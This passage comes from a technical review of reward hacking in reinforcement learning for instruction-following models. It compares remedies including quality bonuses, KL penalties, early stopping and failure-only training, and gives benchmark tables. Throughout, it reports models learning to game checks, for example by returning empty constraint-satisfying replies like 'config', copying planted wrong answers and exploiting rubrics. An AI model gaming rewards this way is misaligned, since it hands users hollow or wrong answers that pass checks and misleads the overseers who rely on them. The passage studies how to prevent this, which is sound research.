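The judges led to higher response quality in three of the four comparisons, while CALIF led to higher constraint satisfaction in all four. Of 11 measures, CALIF beat both judges on ten for Tülu 3 and seven for Qwen3-4B.

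Yoon and colleagues note that the quality comparison favours the judges, because the judges in training used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation. Those instructions cover depth and creativity as well as accuracy, and a model can learn to supply whatever they mention. The Tülu 3 results suggest that this happened to some extent. Training with the larger judge produced the highest quality rating but the lowest score for utility, which measured whether answers were useful and correct. That score was three points below the untrained model's 58.9.

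Both judges have to generate ratings for the responses in training, but the larger one needs more memory because it has 30 billion parameters. The larger judge's higher ratings on both models are still a reason for a developer with enough memory to consider it, especially if people or a different rubric confirm those ratings.

### What the remedies give up

Comparing the share of the gain each remedy kept would be misleading because the studies used different models and benchmarks. IntentCheck's figure of nearly two thirds comes from IFEval, where even the preference bonus kept 45%.

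Two of the teams trained the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B and tested it on IFBench, which allows a fairer comparison. In the study by Pyatkin and colleagues, the model scored 30 with the preference bonus. In the other study, it scored 29.8 with CALIF, and 28.1 and 26.9 with the two judges. All four quality signals led to scores between about 27 and 30, although the teams used different software and settings.

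A model of this size may be unable to meet many more of these constraints while still answering properly. If so, most of the rise to 44.6 under constraint-only training came from making its answers worse, and the remedies gave up little that a user would want. Alternatively, any extra signal may slow down learning about constraints, in which case longer training would close some of the gap. Reporting the share of responses that both pass the check and get a good rating would help show which explanation is right.

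The remedies differ more in how they treat a difficult prompt. These are the advantages in the eight-response group, assuming that each quality signal recognizes the substantive answers correctly:

| Responses | Constraints alone | Preference bonus | IntentCheck | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 substantive, meets the constraint | +1.00 | +2.46 | +2.65 | +1.14 |
| 3 empty, meet the constraint | +1.00 | +0.10 | −0.38 | +0.95 |
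| 4 substantive, break the constraint | −1.00 | −0.69 | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Average of the 5 substantive | −0.60 | −0.06 | +0.23 | −0.57 |

If the one response that does both things were missing, the preference bonus and CALIF would give the same advantages as the constraint reward alone, and training would reinforce the empty replies. IntentCheck would give every response 0, so the model would learn nothing from the prompt. This is safer but wasteful, and makes the choice of prompts more important. It may be one reason Guo and colleagues got better results after removing prompts that were too hard.

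Each signal also leaves part of answer quality unscored. A preference model measures general appeal, so a pleasant answer that misses part of the request can still score above 7. A judge can check for missing parts, but the comparisons with human labels showed that it overlooks many failures. Even an accurate judge is limited by its instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on detailed rubrics. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly on criteria that checked whether the response included something.

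Likelihood is the least direct of these signals, because it measures how typical a text is of the reference policy's answers, not whether the text is true. In an answer about relativistic speed, the CALIF-trained model wrote that the relativistic velocity-addition formula describes how mass increases and time slows down at high speed. The formula actually describes how velocities combine. The mistake reads naturally, so a likelihood test would probably miss it, and the judge still rated the answer 7 out of 10.

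### Paying for the constraint only after the answer

The preference bonus and CALIF both check the constraints first, then add a reward for quality if the response meets at least one. The opposite order would reward a good answer first and add a reward for meeting constraints only if the answer is good.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding it for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Length is the easier target, and in runs like this the model reached a nearly perfect length score first, while its accuracy dipped. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

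They then paid the length reward only when the answer was also correct. On AIME problems, the results were as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

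GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them. With the conditional reward, it raised accuracy above the starting level while eliminating most of the overlong responses. Ordinary GRPO recovered only part of the lost accuracy and left far more responses too long.

In the eight-response example, this order would give the good compliant answer a reward of 2, each good answer that breaks the constraint 1, and each empty reply 0. Under ordinary GRPO, the advantages would be about +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13, so even the good answers that fail the check would be reinforced. An empty reply would always get 0, even if no response in the group was both good and compliant.

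A program can supply the quality signal for maths, but written answers would need a judge or preference model to rate every response, including those that fail the constraints. Any mistakes in those ratings would affect the whole reward instead of just a bonus.

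## Tests of limiting how far the partial reward is trusted

A developer with no reliable measure of answer quality can still limit how much a model learns from the constraint check. Researchers have tried strengthening the KL penalty, stopping training early, and learning only from responses that fail the check.

### A stronger KL penalty

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on constraints alone with seven values of the KL coefficient β between 0 and 0.05. A larger β keeps the model closer to a frozen copy of itself.

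| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Constraints alone, β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Constraints alone, β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 |

At 0.05, the penalty fully preserved quality, but the model learned almost nothing about constraints. With CALIF, the bonus based on likelihood, the model scored 28.78 on constraints at about the same quality.

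A formula that *Wrong the Same Way* discusses helps explain why the penalty did no better. The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty satisfies

```
new probability  ∝  old probability · exp( reward / β )
```

Training therefore doesn't change the relative probability of two responses with equal rewards. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that with pass/fail rewards, training multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. A good answer that passes becomes no more likely relative to an empty reply that passes.

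In the group of eight responses from the theory section, one good answer and three empty replies pass, and four good answers fail. If those are the frozen model's usual proportions and a pass earns 1, the formula gives:

| β | Share that pass | Share that are substantive | Substantive share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% | 25% |
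| 0.05 | Nearly 100% | 25% | 25% |

Changing β trades passes against substance, but the last column never moves.

Real training doesn't follow the formula closely. With β at 0.05, the formula allows far more learning than Yoon and colleagues observed. This is probably partly because the formula assumes that a model can adjust the probability of each response separately, whereas a real update changes many responses at once and incurs a penalty for all of them. With β at 0.001, the formula predicts that passing answers will stay about as good as before, but in real training they got clearly worse on average, even on prompts where the model had already passed.

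*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a limit on how much the share of bad passing responses can change under a KL penalty, assuming idealized training that starts from the frozen model. If *p* is the initial pass rate, the change is at most

```
√( (1 − p) / (2β) )
```

For the eight-response group, guaranteeing a rise of no more than 10 percentage points would require a β of at least 25, which is 500 times the largest value in the experiment, 0.05. At 0.05, the limit is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Small coefficients may still help in practice, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

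### Why a KL penalty failed to stop hacking elsewhere

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a KL penalty but without IntentCheck, their check on the user's intent. The model still took many of the listed shortcuts on trap instructions, and they concluded that a KL penalty can't effectively prevent reward hacking.

This is compatible with the recovery at β = 0.05, because Guo and colleagues set β to 0.005, a tenth as large. Both teams used GRPO in the same training software, so the coefficients are roughly comparable. A weak penalty can allow both learning and shortcuts, while a strong one allows little of either.

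They also measured different things. The average quality rating can rise even if the model still copies a placeholder when given a trap designed to elicit copying. "config" would lower that rating but wouldn't count as one of the listed shortcuts. Nobody has published a hack rate for β = 0.05, so it isn't clear that the stronger penalty would have stopped the copying.

The training data probably mattered too. In their main run, Guo and colleagues went through their set of difficult prompts about ten times. Yoon and colleagues used a set about 26 times as large and went through it only four times. Repeated training on a small set of difficult prompts makes a model more likely to learn shortcuts, so preventing them might require a larger β.

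When IntentCheck was already in use, the weak penalty also slightly lowered the IFEval score, from 83.7% to 82.6%, and the average over 12 general benchmarks, from 67.2 to 65.9. These differences could be noise, but there is no sign here that the penalty helped.

The effect of a coefficient also depends on the size of the reward. Tülu 3 used β = 0.05 for its final 8-billion-parameter model but gave 10 points for a pass. Relative to the reward, that is the same penalty as β = 0.005 with 1 point for a pass.

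### Stopping early

Early stopping limits a model's drift by ending training before the reward stops rising. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes testing the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and choosing the version with the best combined performance on maths and IFEval. The released versions all came from before the end of training.

Some of the developers' 8-billion-parameter runs reached 84.8% on IFEval but did worse on other tests, which lowered the overall average. The developers chose a version that scored 82.4%, 1.3 points above its starting score. If the runs had the same starting score, the developers kept about a third of the available IFEval gain to protect performance on the other tests.

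The trade-off from stopping training early looks a lot like the one from a strong KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found the same similarity when training against an imperfect model of human preferences. With a KL penalty, the true score levelled off earlier in training but was no better at a given distance from the starting model. The paper warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds for instruction following, stopping Yoon's constraint-only run early would offer roughly the same trade-offs between following constraints and answer quality as raising β. Testing this would only require rating the quality of answers from several points in the run.

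Early stopping works best when quality rises before it falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* simulates a checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, training kept improving the true score. At 30%, it rose and then fell, so the peak was a good place to stop. At 50%, it fell from the start. In the eight-response group, three of the four passing responses are empty, which suggests that stopping early would only limit the damage. But the simulation is much simpler than a language model, so these percentages aren't thresholds a developer could use.

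*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a real example of quality rising and then falling. When a weak judge supplied the reward for medical questions, the model's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, the score reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving. Stopping the weak-judge run at step 200 would have avoided that loss, but the score would still have been lower than with the stronger judge.

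Early stopping also requires a test of quality other than the reward to decide when to stop, but a developer can run that test once every hundred steps instead of on every response.

### Trusting only rejections

A KL penalty and early stopping both reduce the influence of every verdict, pass or fail. But in many tasks a fail is much more reliable than a pass. Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list, and the only test checks that it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3. A program that returns 1 for that list is certainly wrong, but a program that passes could still be wrong, for example because it always returns the last number.

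Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this *one-sided verifiability*. They measure it with two rates:

```
q_neg = share of rejected responses that are wrong
q_pos = share of accepted responses that are wrong
```

A one-sided check has a *q_neg* close to 100% and a *q_pos* well above zero. The researchers calculated both rates before training, using complete tests or known answers that the models never received as rewards. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-4B, then Qwen3-8B:

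| Benchmark and partial check | q_neg | q_pos | Wrong responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100%, 100% | 20.7%, 19.7% | 91.3%, 91.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100%, 100% | 24.0%, 25.9% | 89.2%, 88.0% |
| TACO, public tests | 100%, 100% | 64.5%, 66.8% | 87.9%, 82.5% |
| ZebraLogic, format and allowed values | 100%, 100% | 73.0%, 77.5% | 34.8%, 56.2% |
| OlympiadBench, model checks its own work | 95.8%, 97.4% | 46.3%, 44.4% | 12.5%, 8.8% |

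The first three benchmarks contain programming problems. CodeContests has an average of 1.9 public tests per problem and 12 in the full set, while LiveCodeBench has 2.6 public tests and 40 in the full set. In ZebraLogic, a model must work out which features belong to which house. The partial check requires a complete grid of allowed values but doesn't test it against the clues, so about three quarters of passing answers were wrong.

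*q_pos* depends on both the difficulty of the task and the check. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If 30 of 100 programs are correct, 7 wrong ones also pass, so 19% of the passing programs are wrong. If only 5 are correct, about 66% of the passing programs are wrong. Task difficulty explains most of the difference in *q_pos* between CodeContests and TACO, whose tests reject similar shares of wrong programs.

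### Learning from failures alone

The method that Xu and colleagues propose, NOPO, lowers the probability of responses that fail and gives no direct reward to those that pass. For each failed response *y*, it uses the loss

```
loss(y) = (2 / β) · log( 1 + ( p_current(y) / p_frozen(y) )^β )
```

Here β is 0.1 and controls how quickly the downward push on a response fades. It isn't the KL coefficient. The push has a strength of 1 when the current and frozen models give the response the same probability. If training then makes each token in a 300-token response about 10% less likely, the strength falls to roughly 0.1, so the model doesn't keep moving away from a failure it has already made unlikely.

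The second part of the method is a weight for each group of responses to the same prompt. By default, the weight is the share of responses that pass, so it is 0.25 if 4 of 16 pass. If none pass, the weight is zero, because the failures show what to avoid but not that the model can do better.

Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on the five benchmarks above. They report pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. The table gives averages:

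| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.85 | 44.94 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 |
| Passes given a tenth of the weight of failures | 50.69 | 48.84 |
| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 |

NOPO beat GRPO in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B, where GRPO scored 76.97 and NOPO 76.52. When the model checked its own work there, it caught only 8.8% of wrong solutions, so NOPO had few failures to train on.

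NOPO also made passing the public tests a more reliable sign of a correct program on CodeContests. Among Qwen3-4B's programs that passed, the share that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO, whereas GRPO raised it. The main experiments trained and evaluated the models on the same problems, though the hidden tests were not used in training. NOPO also outperformed GRPO on new problems. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.49 on three other programming benchmarks with NOPO and 23.30 with GRPO, compared with 23.66 before training.

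The comparison depends heavily on the choice of pass@16. With one attempt per problem on CodeContests, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 25.04 to 37.23, while NOPO raised it only to 26.87. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. NOPO seems to preserve a wider variety of solutions, which helps a user who can generate many programs and test them all, but GRPO would be better on these benchmarks for a user who wants one answer.

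NOPO also needs a form of early stopping. Long training on failures can make a model's output increasingly random, so the researchers watched for this and kept the last version saved before it happened.

### Would it prevent "config"?

The results on programming don't show that NOPO would protect written answers. In the eight-response group, half the responses pass, so the group weight is 0.5. At the start of training, the two methods push on the responses like this:

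| Responses | GRPO advantage | NOPO push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 substantive, meets the constraint | +1.0 | 0 |
| 3 empty, meet the constraint | +1.0 | 0 |
| 4 substantive, break the constraint | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Average of the 5 substantive | −0.6 | −0.4 |

NOPO no longer reinforces the empty replies directly, but it still lowers the probability of four of the five substantive answers. If the lost probability goes to the passing responses in proportion to their existing probabilities, the empty replies get three quarters of it.

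NOPO gives failures −1 and passes 0, which is the same as giving passes 1 and failures 0, then subtracting 1 from both. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of this kind of update, so at the start of training NOPO should on average move a model in the same direction on each prompt as a plain reward for passing. Individual updates still differ, because NOPO doesn't directly reinforce the passing responses the model sampled.

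The group weight may therefore matter more than ignoring the passes. For Qwen3-8B, suppressing failures without the weight gave an average of 49.35, so the weight accounts for most of the improvement from GRPO's 48.27 to NOPO's 52.13. The weight could also help with constraints, because empty replies spread most easily on difficult prompts. GRPO strongly favoured the bare list of musical terms, the only one of eight responses to pass. NOPO would give that list no direct reward and would suppress the seven proper answers with a weight of only 1/8.

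A failed check is also weaker evidence against a written answer than against a program. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but an explanation that uses one word six times instead of five may still give the user nearly everything they wanted. NOPO would treat that explanation as a failure and suppress it. ZebraLogic is the closest of the five benchmarks to a format constraint, but even its check requires a complete grid, so an empty reply fails.

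Learning only from penalties could also push the model further towards very short replies. *RLVP* (2026) warns of a similar danger for AI agents that operate phones, where a badly designed penalty can teach an agent to do nothing, roughly the equivalent of replying only "Config". The paper's method penalizes each action that breaks a rule, such as acting without proper authentication, but keeps a reward for completing the task.

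Xu and colleagues didn't test NOPO on open-ended instruction following, and I found no published test by anyone else. A useful test would train the same model separately with NOPO and GRPO on the IFBench training prompts, then compare the quality of the answers that pass the verifier.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows why no method of this kind can guarantee success. Suppose the verifier accepts both "config" and a proper explanation. One user might want a one-word label and another an explanation, but the verifier's scores are identical in both cases. A method that relies only on those scores therefore makes the same update for both users, and that update must be wrong for at least one of them.

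Checking a sample of the accepted responses can supply the missing information. In an experiment in the same paper, a small model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a wrong answer that ended in the correct two digits, so copying it earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of responses passed but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added a correction that used true verdicts on accepted responses to make the wrong ones less likely. Accuracy was 97.2% when every accepted response had a verdict and 95.2% when only a quarter did. Those verdicts were exact, but a verdict on the quality of an explanation would have to come from a person or a judge model.
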